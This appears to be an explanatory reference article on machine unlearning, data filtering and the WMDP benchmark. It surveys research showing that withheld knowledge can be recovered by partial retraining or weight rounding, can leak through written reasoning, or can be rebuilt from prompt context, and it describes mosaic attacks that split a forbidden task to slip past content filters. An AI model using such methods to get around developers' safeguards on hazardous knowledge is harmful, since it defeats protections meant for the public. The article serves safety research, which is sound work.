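# Withheld Knowledge and Intact Reasoning: How AI Models Can Work Out What They Were Not Taught

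## What it means for a model to know, to forget and to work something out

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of documents, from which it learns facts and skills, including some that could help a person do serious harm with a pathogen or a computer network. Several developers and research groups have therefore tried to withhold dangerous knowledge from their models, either by removing documents on a subject before training or by altering the trained model so that it stops answering questions on that subject. They usually check the result by asking the model questions and counting the right answers. They tend to infer from a low score that the model lacks the knowledge, and from the lack of knowledge that it cannot help. Either inference can fail, because a model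 that never learned an answer can still find it in a document or work it out.

### What the weights hold and what the prompt adds

A model stores what it learns in billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that word a little more probable. After enough passages, the model can name the capital of France without consulting a source. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that an administrator can find and delete a record in a database, but nobody can cleanly locate one fact among a model's parameters and remove it.

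A model's weights may also hold facts that it fails to produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after seeing the original article up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four plain questions about it, two of which reversed the fact (for example, "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" instead of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?"). The strongest models stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. When models built for extended reasoning could think before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most a fifth of the facts they had not stored. So even when nobody has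 tried to hide anything, a wrong answer has at least two possible causes: the model did not store the fact, or it stored the fact but failed to recall it.

A model can also use the text in its prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. The prompt is everything the model receives while in use, such as the user's question, a pasted document or a page fetched by a search tool. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes models picking up new patterns from examples in the prompt, including patterns absent from their training, with no change to the weights. The paper offers a partial explanation. In the building block that these models repeat many times, processing a question together with its context is mathematically equivalent to processing the question alone with slightly altered weights, and the alteration lasts only as long as the context does.

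*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares a temporary and a more permanent way to give a model the information in a document. The model can compute a temporary memory from the document and use it to answer. Or a developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of data, so that the information is stored in the weights and the model answers with an empty prompt.

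### One closing day, four situations

Suppose the Lantern Museum, in a fictional town, closes every Tuesday, and someone asks a model which day it closes.

In the simplest case, the museum's website was among the training documents, and the model remembers that the museum is closed on Tuesdays. If the developer wants to keep the closing day secret and trains the same model to reply that it does not know, the model no longer states the day, but the day is still in its weights. This is suppressed recall. If another developer deletes every page that mentions the closing day before training begins, the knowledge is absent because the model never learned it. The model can still read the answer from the opening hours if a visitor pastes the museum's leaflet into the prompt.

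The remaining situation starts with the same uninformed model, but the visitor has three notices instead of a leaflet. The town council lists the museum as open six days a week. A poster advertises guided tours of the galleries during opening hours, every day from Wednesday to Sunday. A voucher offers half-price admission on Mondays. None of the notices mentions a closing day, and no two of them are enough to identify it. The council's list and the poster still leave Monday or Tuesday, and without the council's list the museum might be open every day. All three together leave only Tuesday. Inference is reaching a conclusion by reasoning rather than by remembering it. A compositional derivation is an inference that combines several sources, none of which states the conclusion.

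Instead of being in the prompt, the notices could have been in three unrelated training documents that the developer's search for closing days missed. Conclusions that follow from such documents can go unused for a long time. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes reversals and syllogisms as information hidden in the training data, which becomes easier to reach once a developer has the model draw the inferences in its prompt and then fine-tunes it on them.

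Leaving scattered notices aside, only the model that remembers will answer Tuesday when the prompt is empty. The model with suppressed recall and the model that never learned the day will either answer that they do not know or guess. A tester cannot tell from that reply whether the day is still in the weights, or what the model would do if given a leaflet or three notices.

### Ways of withholding knowledge

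Developers have four main tools for keeping a model from giving out information it should not. Each tool may change what information the model stores, how it behaves, or how people can use it.

Refusal training teaches a finished model to decline harmful requests but does not remove the knowledge it would need to answer them. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) called it the primary safeguard at the time and noted that attackers can get past it.

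In data filtering, the developer removes documents or passages on a subject from the training data before training the model. This is the closest anyone can come to making the knowledge truly absent, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will never produce the information. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. Even if a developer deletes every document that contains the number, the model may still generate it, having learned from other documents what phone numbers look like. Users can also add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues observed.

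The word "unlearning" covers several operations. In the broad sense it means changing an already trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want a stricter definition, under which a procedure unlearns part of a training set only if the model it produces is statistically indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch without that part. Much of the research published as unlearning does not attempt this, and in many cases the methods change only the model's behaviour, not what it remembers. Yoon and colleagues would call these methods suppression if they lower the probability of certain outputs, obfuscation if they scramble the model's internal signals on the chosen subject, editing if they overwrite one fact with another, and refusal if they teach the model to say "I don't know". According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the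 field, researchers settle for less because true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which is difficult at scale and may make the model less useful.

Input and output classifiers are separate programs that inspect what a user sends and what the model returns, and block whatever they recognise as harmful. They restrict how the model is used but do not change its weights. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter blocking pictures of Spider-Man must have learned what Spider-Man looks like, so a developer who removes that knowledge from the model still keeps it elsewhere in the system. Classifiers also depend on the developer running the system, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it without them.

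The choice of tool depends partly on what counts as a model's knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) includes the contents of the parameters and the prompt, as well as whatever the model can retrieve. Data filtering and unlearning affect only the parameters.

### WMDP and the problem of guessing

Researchers commonly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), built by Li and colleagues, to judge these tools on hazardous subjects. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which uses them to test an unlearning method, reports roughly 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

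Publishing questions about how to make weapons would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover proxy knowledge, which precedes, is closely related to or forms part of the hazardous knowledge and correlates with it. At least two experts checked each question, and specialists removed anything sensitive. To test whether the proxy tracks the hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues took 122 biology questions they had set aside as too sensitive to publish and gave them to two models before and after unlearning. Both times, the models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. That is decent evidence that a model that lacks the proxy knowledge also lacks the hazardous knowledge, at least as measured by multiple-choice questions.

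Multiple-choice questions measure knowledge imperfectly because a model can get some of them right by guessing. With four options, picking at random scores 25% on average. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology part. When they showed three models the four options without the question, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right this way, nearly a third of the total. O'Brien and colleagues removed these and kept the other 868 as a more robust set.

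They also made a version that never shows the options side by side, using the 1,076 questions that make sense in this form. A program presents the question, measures the probability the model gives each possible answer on its own, and takes the most probable as the model's choice. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 72% on the full biology part, 65% on the robust set and 46% on the version without visible options. Since all three cover the same subject, a good part of the 72% seems to come from the format. The format may account for less than the drop suggests, because some of the 405 discarded questions may have had one option that was plainly true and three that were not, and recognising a true statement takes knowledge.

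Because of this distortion, a high score overstates what a model remembers. A score somewhat above 25% after filtering or unlearning may reflect leftover knowledge or only test-taking skill.

### Closed-book and open-book scores

WMDP is a closed-book test, which means the model gets only the question. In an open-book test, the model also gets a text that contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents on hazardous biology out of the training data for general language models. To test these models, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions that can be asked with or without such a text.

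Before comparing two such scores it helps to take out the effect of blind guessing. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest, where it will be right one time in four. Its score p is then k + 0.25(1 − k), and solving for k gives

k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75.

Suppose a model scores 27% closed-book and 85% open-book on an invented test about the opening hours of a thousand fictional museums. Correcting for guessing changes the closed-book score to (0.27 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 3%, and the open-book score to (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75, or 80%. The difference grows from 58 points to about 77. The 3% is barely distinguishable from zero, since on a thousand questions luck alone typically moves a pure guesser's uncorrected score by more than a point in either direction.

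The formula corrects only for random guessing. It lowers the longest-answer rule's score from 46% to 28%, which still looks like some knowledge of biology, though the rule uses none. Chance correction makes scores easier to compare, but it does not replace better questions.

A much higher score on the open-book test than on the closed-book test shows that the model can find the relevant passage and apply it to the question. In the closed-book test, it mostly lacked the information rather than the ability to use it. The gap doesn't explain why the closed-book score is low, since suppressed recall and absent knowledge can both produce a low score. The text may also help the model recall what it already knows. Calderon and colleagues got models to produce facts by showing them the surrounding article with the answer left out, and a passage in an open-book test could prompt suppressed recall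 in the same way. A passage on the same subject that lacks the answer would be a fair control.

The gap also doesn't show that the model worked anything out, because the text contained the answer, as the museum's leaflet did. A test of inference would have to supply the three notices instead. Nor is the gap a measure of uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than with other available means, since a visitor who holds the leaflet can read it without help.

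Li and colleagues wrote that models with a low score on their benchmark "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". They added that a model with a high score might still be harmless if it could not reason well enough to combine what it knew into a sequence of steps. The opposite case is a model that reasons well, remembers little of the subject and has sources to work from. What can a developer infer from a low closed-book score about what that model can help with?

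## Unlearned facts that are still in the weights

To make a model unlearn a subject, a developer trains it to do badly on questions about that subject. A low score afterwards therefore mostly confirms that the training worked, and is much weaker evidence that the facts are gone from the weights.

### The unlearning objective

Unlearning usually starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains ordinary text that it should handle as well as before. The developer then adjusts the weights to make one number as small as possible. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give the standard form, which with λ in place of their α is

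L = L_forget + λ · L_retain.

The forget loss, L_forget, is high while the model still reproduces the forget set and falls as it stops. The retain loss, L_retain, rises as the model gets worse on the retain set or drifts from its earlier behaviour there. The weight λ sets how heavily that damage counts against progress in forgetting. Training can wreck the model if λ is zero, and hardly changes it if λ is very high. No single value suits every model. When Atil and colleagues used a program to adjust λ while training models to stop producing toxic language, it ended at 0.41 for one model of about seven billion parameters and at 78 for another.

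Methods differ mostly in how they define the forget loss. Gradient difference runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, so the actual next words become less probable. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, works on the signals that pass between the model's layers. Its forget loss is the squared distance between these signals on the forget set and a fixed random target, and its retain loss is the squared distance between the signals on the retain set and those of an untouched copy of the model.

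The formula doesn't measure whether a fact is gone. Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "The Lantern Museum is closed on Tuesdays". The forget loss falls once the model stops giving "Tuesdays" a high probability. Training can achieve this by erasing whatever connects the museum with Tuesday, or by adding a small change that blocks the word just before output. The forget loss can be equally low in both cases. Blocking may well disturb the rest of the model less, in which case it gives a lower retain loss and training tends towards it.

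### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of removal, under which the weights after unlearning should not depend on the removed answer. Suppose a procedure has removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true year had been 1949 instead of 1948, and the training documents had said so, the weights after unlearning would differ only by chance. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the weights before unlearning, U is the procedure, Y is the answer and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger devised an indirect test.

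Suppose a model learns the closing days of a hundred fictional museums, each drawn at random from four possible days, and a developer then makes it unlearn them all. A tester retrains the model on eighty of the museums and asks about the other twenty. The eighty days contain no clue to the twenty, so a model that never learned them would guess and get about five right. If the unlearned model gets eighteen right, most of those days must still have been in its weights after the unlearning, because the retraining could not have supplied them. The retraining undid a general habit of withholding closing days, which had also covered the other twenty museums.

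Earlier researchers measured how quickly a model relearned the forgotten facts themselves. Their results are harder to interpret because they taught the model the same answers they then tested it on, and they had no reliable baseline for how long a model without the facts should take to learn them.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used four sets of facts: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU (a broad academic test), a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions, and random birth years for randomly generated names. They divided each set into five groups of 157 facts. They used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers for unlearning, each at a strength that lowered the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%. They then retrained the model on four groups (628 facts)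 and tested it on the fifth.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Relaxing the retain loss made little difference, and retraining often brought the answers back even with λ at zero.

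The results were different for the birth years, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Even these low rates overstate recovery because they don't correct for guessing. A model that knew every answer before unlearning and guesses among four options afterwards still has a recovery rate of 25%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, researchers who test unlearning on invented facts they taught the model may overestimate how well their method works on knowledge from the original training.

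The birth years are also the best test for telling hidden memory from fresh deduction, because they are random and can't be deduced. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the high recovery after RMU must come from memory. For the event years, some of the 88% could come from reasoning, because a model can narrow down an event's date from related facts, such as who was president at the time. That share is probably small, because the model had much the same surrounding knowledge before the retraining and still scored poorly.

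Deeb and Roger also checked that their test finds facts known to be in the weights. They taught a model random birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they made it unlearn some people's birth years and keep others by changing only the second half, so the facts stayed in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

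A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest, even though they were still in the weights. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't be divided into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

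Later work has mostly supported the finding. Atil and colleagues still describe current methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge as shallow or recoverable. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) warns that a model can pass tests of its outputs while its internal signals keep recoverable traces of the forget set. More hopefully, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that when models unlearned four topics one after another with a method called JensUn++, the forgotten knowledge did not resurface along the way. This result doesn't show how the same models would do on Deeb and Roger's test, in which the tester deliberately retrains them on some of the forgotten facts.

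### Deducing a fact that is really gone

Even a model that has lost a fact completely may be able to work it out again. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give an example from Harry Potter. A model made to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer that fact if it still knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

Wang and colleagues call unlearning superficial if it only lowers the model's confidence in the target fact to some low threshold. Deep unlearning must also break the chains of other facts that lead to the target. A chain needs every fact in it, so they set its confidence to that of its least certain fact. For example, if the target is that Ron and Ginny are siblings, and the model's confidence is 90% that Arthur is Ron's father and 80% that he is Ginny's, the chain has a confidence of 80%. Pushing either fact below the threshold breaks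 it. Their method, DUMIC, searches the model for such chains and picks the set of facts with the lowest total confidence whose removal breaks all of them. Here it would remove the fact that Arthur is Ginny's father. If the model had also learned that Molly is the mother of both, it would need to remove another fact to break that second chain.

In experiments on two models of about 30 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that unlearning only the target facts left those facts inferable. Their evaluation checks whether the model still holds every link in a chain of facts leading to the target, so it shows that the target can be deduced, but not that the model will deduce it. DUMIC also removes true, harmless facts that nobody wanted to hide, and a target can still be inferred through any chain the search misses.

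### Chains of related questions

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of chains that run in the other direction, from the forgotten fact to one of its consequences. For example, one forgotten fact is that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. The benchmark question, which does not mention France, is on which continent he held citizenship.

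A program generated questions of six logical kinds. Some involve a chain like this one, while others involve applying a general rule to a case, eliminating alternatives, reasoning back from a false consequence, replacing a name with an alias, or finding what two things have in common. The program produced 500 questions of each kind from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and a smaller set about the Harry Potter books. Qian and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

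They applied six unlearning methods to each model. Gradient ascent is gradient difference without the retain loss, and RMU is the method described above. Negative preference optimization treats the answers to be forgotten as bad answers. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. PALU flattens the model's probabilities for likely words where a sensitive answer begins, and attention shifting reduces the weight the model gives to important words in the forget set.

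Their measure of forgetting, forget quality, is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before it. At 100% the model gets nothing right any more, at 0% unlearning has had no effect, and below zero the model has improved. These are some of the results for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Arguing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
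| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| Negative preference optimization | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

After negative preference optimization, the model kept nearly three quarters of its accuracy when it had to reason backward from a false consequence, although direct questions alone would suggest that most of the knowledge was gone. Indirect questions do not always recover more knowledge than direct ones. After gradient ascent, chain questions recovered less.

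A model can answer an indirect question correctly without remembering the unlearned fact. If it says that Louis Joseph was a citizen of a European country, it may be using the unlearned fact that he was French. It may also be going by his name or by other facts about his life that it was allowed to keep, or it may be guessing, which is easier here because there are far fewer continents than countries. Forget quality compares a model only with itself before unlearning and does not correct for guessing. If a model correctly answered 80% of some kind of question before unlearning and could get 40% by guessing, its forget quality would be only 50% even if it had forgotten everything. A comparison with a model that never learned the facts would separate these explanations.

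A high forget quality can also be misleading, because a model that reasons badly will fail multi-step questions even if it remembers the facts. Unlearning the Wikidata facts with PALU halved Llama's score on a separate set of hard reasoning problems, while using RMU barely changed it.

Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the lost answers with three methods, none of which adds information about the forgotten facts. One draws several answers instead of only the most probable, another changes the emphasis of the prompt, and the last stores the weights with less precision, as people routinely do to run models on smaller computers. This last method, rounding, gives the clearest evidence that the facts are still in the weights. Unlearning may change a weight so slightly that the old and new values round to the same number, and the rounded model then behaves much as it did before unlearning.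 After gradient ascent or negative preference optimization, rounding brought back 78–87% of the lost direct answers in all three models, which guessing would rarely achieve.

The results from drawing several answers are harder to interpret. Qian and colleagues counted a fact as recovered if at least one of five answers was correct, and a model that picked at random among six continents would meet that standard about 60% of the time. This may partly explain why they often found answers to multi-step questions easier to recover than answers to direct ones. Recovery also depended heavily on the method and the model. With attention shifting, rounding restored 79% of the direct answers in the 14-billion-parameter model and none in the 32-billion-parameter one.

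### Leaks in the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a fact they were trained to forget can appear in those steps. According to *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026), earlier research found that some models gave evasive final answers after revealing, in their reasoning, the facts they were supposed to forget.

Training a model to forget facts in its reasoning as well as its answers can break the reasoning. R²MU, an earlier method, pushes the internal signals behind sensitive reasoning steps towards random values. When Maccoby and Wang tested it on questions about authors the model had been trained to forget, the reasoning became incoherent or endlessly repeated text 95–100% of the time. R²MU still got a perfect score for keeping facts out of the answers, because almost none of the answer text was legible.

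REDaCT does not change the model's weights. A small separate program checks the model's reasoning one sentence at a time. If a sentence reveals a forgotten fact, REDaCT cuts the text off just before it and inserts a string of numbers, learned in advance, that steers the model towards saying it does not know. The model then continues from that point. For example, a model asked who wrote the invented novel *Crimson Horizon* might start with "Let me think about this" and then name the author. REDaCT keeps the opening, removes the sentence that names the author, and steers the model to finish by saying that it lacks the information.

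Maccoby and Wang tested REDaCT on two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, that had learned facts about fictional authors. With the larger model, no forgotten fact appeared in any final answer, whether they made it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Its reasoning scored between 0.977 and 1 on a scale where 1 means no leak. Apart from R²MU, the best competing method kept the facts out of 67.5% of answers. REDaCT also did little harm to general performance, which scored between 0.771 and 0.786, compared with 0.787 for the untreated model.

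These questions came directly from the forget set, which also supplied the training data for the leak detector. A fairer test used new, indirect questions, each based on about three of the original ones. The final answers still showed no leaks, and the reasoning scored 0.990 for the two larger groups of authors but 0.921 for the smallest.

REDaCT leaves the weights unchanged, so the memory is still there. Maccoby and Wang describe it as mitigation rather than deletion, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. Its one advantage over methods that target memory is that the detector checks what a sentence reveals, so it should in principle also catch a fact that the model has just deduced. But it may miss a leak that is spread over several sentences, as the steps of a deduction often are.

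### Removal and suppression as different goals

Bogen and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from treating removal and suppression as the same goal. Suppressing an output leaves the information in the model, and removing training data does not prevent the output. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with permissive licences. Those pictures included people's own holiday photographs from Disney World, and the model could still produce something that looked like Mickey Mouse.

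The example also shows how hard it is to decide what to remove. Deleting only the official pictures of Mickey Mouse leaves the holiday photographs, but deleting every cartoon mouse also removes much that nobody objected to. For this reason, Bogen and colleagues put quotation marks around "gold standard", the usual name for retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data. They doubted that the technical methods would improve much soon, and advised policymakers to expect reasonable efforts from developers instead of perfect results.

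Later work has answered part of this critique. For facts that form a clear network, such as family relations, DUMIC offers a systematic way to choose what else to remove, although it depends on finding the relevant chains. Broader subjects have no comparable network to work from. Researchers also still use the retrained model as their reference, as *Erased, but Not Gone* recommends. This works well for finding leftover memory, but a model retrained without any statement that Ron and Ginny are siblings can still infer it from their parents. Even an unlearning method that matched retraining perfectly would therefore not prevent the model from working out the answer.

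## The argument that perfect unlearning is not enough

In the June 2024 paper *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov and eight colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that even a perfect unlearning method, one that leaves none of the targeted facts in the weights, would fall short for one important purpose. The paper reports no experiments. The researchers assume the developer has removed everything it set out to remove, and ask what the model can still do once a user prompts it.

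### Deleting data and preventing an act

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two uses of unlearning. In unlearning for privacy, the developer removes a particular part of the training data, such as one person's records, and aims to match a model trained without it. In unlearning for content regulation, the developer aims to make the model unable to do something by removing whatever knowledge the developer believes it depends on, wherever in the training data that knowledge came from.

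Their argument covers only content regulation. Suppose a company deletes a woman's medical records from a model at her request, and her doctor later pastes the same records into a prompt. The model will discuss them, but the company has still done what she asked, because her request was about training data. By contrast, a developer who wanted a model that cannot discuss some subject has failed as soon as anyone gets it to do so. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, doubt that removing a person's data is enough to protect her privacy. In their example, a model retrained without her data still infers something about her health from her address and a few demographic details, because it has learned about similar people.

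Eleni Triantafillou, who co-wrote *UnUnlearning*, later helped to make a similar distinction more exact in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a training set D, a forget set S, and the set S_full of every training example of the concept that S illustrates. Untraining should produce the model that would have come from training on D without S, and unlearning the one that would have come from training on D without S_full. In the paper's illustration, the data are shapes, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because it has seen plenty of others, but it fails on the star because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning, it recognises no circles or stars. The argument in *UnUnlearning* applies even to this more demanding goal.

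### Cats, tigers and zebras

Shumailov and colleagues build their example from six features, which they treat as the smallest units of knowledge and call axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. They use the features to define three animals, which they call theorems:

- A cat has an ear, an eye and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big, is striped and gallops.

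The definitions are only meant to show how one piece of knowledge depends on others. A real zebra would be a tiger under these definitions, because it also has ears, eyes and a tail.

Suppose the developer forbids any reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has all six features and knows what a cat is. A user defines an invented word, "glim", as a big, striped cat and asks whether a certain animal is a glim. The model can answer, although neither its training data nor the prompt mentions tigers.

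The developer could try to prevent this by removing a feature as well. Tigers need five of the six features, so removing any one of those would work. But without ear, eye or tail the model would also lose cats, and without big or striped it would lose zebras. Tigers don't need galloping, so removing it would make the model lose zebras without affecting tigers.

Real subjects present the same difficulty. As Cooper and colleagues point out, a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but removing all of it would be far too broad. It may not even be clear what to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition of unlearning to concepts with an identifiable set of training examples, and say that a general ability, such as detecting edges in images, may have no such set. Knowing what stripes are is probably closer to a general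 ability than to knowledge of tigers, since a model can learn it from zebras, deckchairs or shirts.

### From the example to a general claim

The general argument runs as follows:

1. The developer wants a model that cannot perform a forbidden task.
2. No unlearning method can do better than a model that never trained on the forbidden knowledge.
3. Such a model still has the knowledge that the forbidden knowledge is made of, because permitted tasks need it.
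4. The model can also learn from its prompt.
5. Someone can therefore put the missing piece in the prompt, and the model will perform the task.

If this is right, perfect unlearning does not achieve the developer's aim, and imperfect methods are unlikely to. Data filtering has the same weakness. Shumailov and colleagues use "ununlearning" for reintroducing both knowledge that a model lost and knowledge that it never learned.

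Most complaints about unlearning are about faults in particular methods. For example, *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) found that a model trained on question-and-answer pairs may forget when Stephen King was born and still pick the right year in a multiple-choice test. The paper proposes a method that might fix this, but the argument above would still hold, because its premise is that the removal was complete.

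Shumailov and colleagues express the claim as a formula:

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

Here M is the original model, X̂ is the forbidden knowledge and M̂ is the model after unlearning it. In the example, the left side is the original model's answer to a question about tigers, and the right side is the unlearned model's answer to the same question preceded by a definition of a tiger. The formula means that the two answers are about the same. It sets no limit on what the prompt contains. If the prompt may include the complete answer, the formula is true of almost any model that can read, so it is not very informative. It matters most when the prompt is much shorter than the model's answer, or much easier to obtain.

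With existing unlearning methods, the formula sometimes fails. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) applied six methods to two models, of two and eight billion parameters, that had learned facts about fictional authors. They then asked about the forgotten facts with the answer in the prompt, and had a language model grade the replies from 0 to 1. On the smaller model, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%, depending on the method. After RMU, the method published with WMDP, neither model scored above 0.05, and the smaller one often produced gibberish. After negative preference optimization, the smaller model claimed that an author grew up in Tokyo when the answer in its prompt was Karachi.

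Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect, since people reasonably expect a model to work with documents they give it. They added a third term to the usual forget and retain losses to keep the unlearned model's answers close to the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten text. With this term, all three methods they modified scored at least 0.95 on questions asked with the text, while scores without the text rose by only about two points on average. So a model can lack a fact in its weights and still use it when it appears in the prompt, as the formula requires.

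A developer who wants to prevent an act might prefer to leave the defect in place, but it would be an unreliable safeguard. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining a model on some of the facts RMU had hidden brought back most of the others. A user could also try describing the subject under another name. A model that never learned the facts should not have the defect, and O'Brien and colleagues could check this by giving their filtered models a source text.

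### Reachable facts and the number of steps

A simple notation, which is this reference's own and does not come from *UnUnlearning*, helps to show what the argument depends on. Let K be the knowledge the model retains, C the context in its prompt, and f the withheld fact. Then

K ∪ C ⊢ f

means that f follows from K and C together, in which case f is reachable. A closed-book test leaves C almost empty, so a low score doesn't show that f is unreachable with a fuller prompt. Yoon and colleagues make a related complaint about unlearning benchmarks, which they say can reward a method for surface-level non-disclosure while capabilities derived from the knowledge remain. To make f unreachable for every possible C, though, is too much to ask, because C could simply be f.

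The notation so far does not show how much reasoning f requires. K ∪ C ⊢ₙ f means that f follows from K ∪ C in at most n steps, each of which applies one definition. Suppose the prompt defines a glim as a big, striped cat and describes a big, striped animal with an ear, an eye and a tail. The model must first conclude that the animal is a cat and then that it is a glim, so it can reach the answer with n = 2 but not with n = 1. If the user instead defines a glim by all five features, one step is enough. If the user states that the animal is a glim, the model needs no steps. Users can make up for a model's weak reasoning by supplying more information, but they have to know more to do so.

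Without a limit on reasoning steps, a model that keeps the features and receives the definition does as well as one that remembers tigers, but a limit can prevent it from deriving facts that follow from the information it has. The limit also depends on the model. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete two steps correctly 81% of the time, but twenty steps only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete twenty steps correctly 82% of the time. The same removal could therefore protect a fact in one model and fail in its successor, even if both retain the same knowledge. Real errors are not independent, and a model that checks its work may correct some of them, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the conclusion can change.

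Counting steps also leaves out the difficulty of finding the right ones. If ten rules apply at every point, there are a million possible paths of six steps. The glim prompt avoids this search by giving the model both the target and its definition. Discovering something without being told what to look for is much harder, and researchers have measured how far models get by having them reinvent algorithms they could no longer recall. Extra information can be a problem too. Peng and colleagues found that models answered less well when the relevant text sat in a long, noisy paragraph or beside conflicting statements, whereas in logic, adding premises never makes a conclusion unreachable.

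Shumailov and colleagues concede part of this objection. They limit their conclusion to models with strong in-context learning and accept that for some tasks a description alone is not enough.

### What the user must already know

A user who can write "a big, striped cat" already knows what a tiger is. It's unclear what the developer has failed to protect. The formula compares two models, so it can be true even if the user learns nothing from either.

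How much protection unlearning gives depends on how hard the missing piece is to get. The definition of a tiger is short and anyone can find it, and the model supplies everything else, so removing the definition protects very little. If the missing piece is rare and contains most of the difficulty, removing it does protect against people who lack it, even if the model could use the piece once given it.

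Cooper and colleagues describe cases in between. One user may have complete instructions from another source but need the model to explain parts of them. Another may lack only a single detail that is harmless on its own. Because the same model could help these two users but not a third, a developer can't judge the danger from the model alone.

The user may not need to have the missing information. If the model has a search tool, C can include whatever the tool finds. Removal then mainly protects information that the tool can't find or that the user wouldn't think to ask for. Experiments with people are needed to measure how much more a person gains from a model and a source than from the source alone.

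### Filtering and its limits

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filtering, which screens users' queries and the model's responses. The filter has to run continuously because a user can reintroduce the forbidden knowledge at any time. Filtering has a clear advantage over unlearning because it can target a combination of concepts. For example, a filter can block questions about big, striped cats while allowing questions about small cats and about big, striped animals that gallop.

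Citing earlier theoretical work, they admit that filtering also has fundamental computational limits, partly because a query's meaning depends on its context. In a mosaic attack, a user splits a forbidden task into parts that each look acceptable. For example, the user might ask in one conversation which animals are cats and in another which are big and striped, then compare the lists. A filter that checks each conversation separately would allow both. A filter strict enough to block every question about stripes would also block questions about zebras, which is the same damage that removing the feature would have caused.

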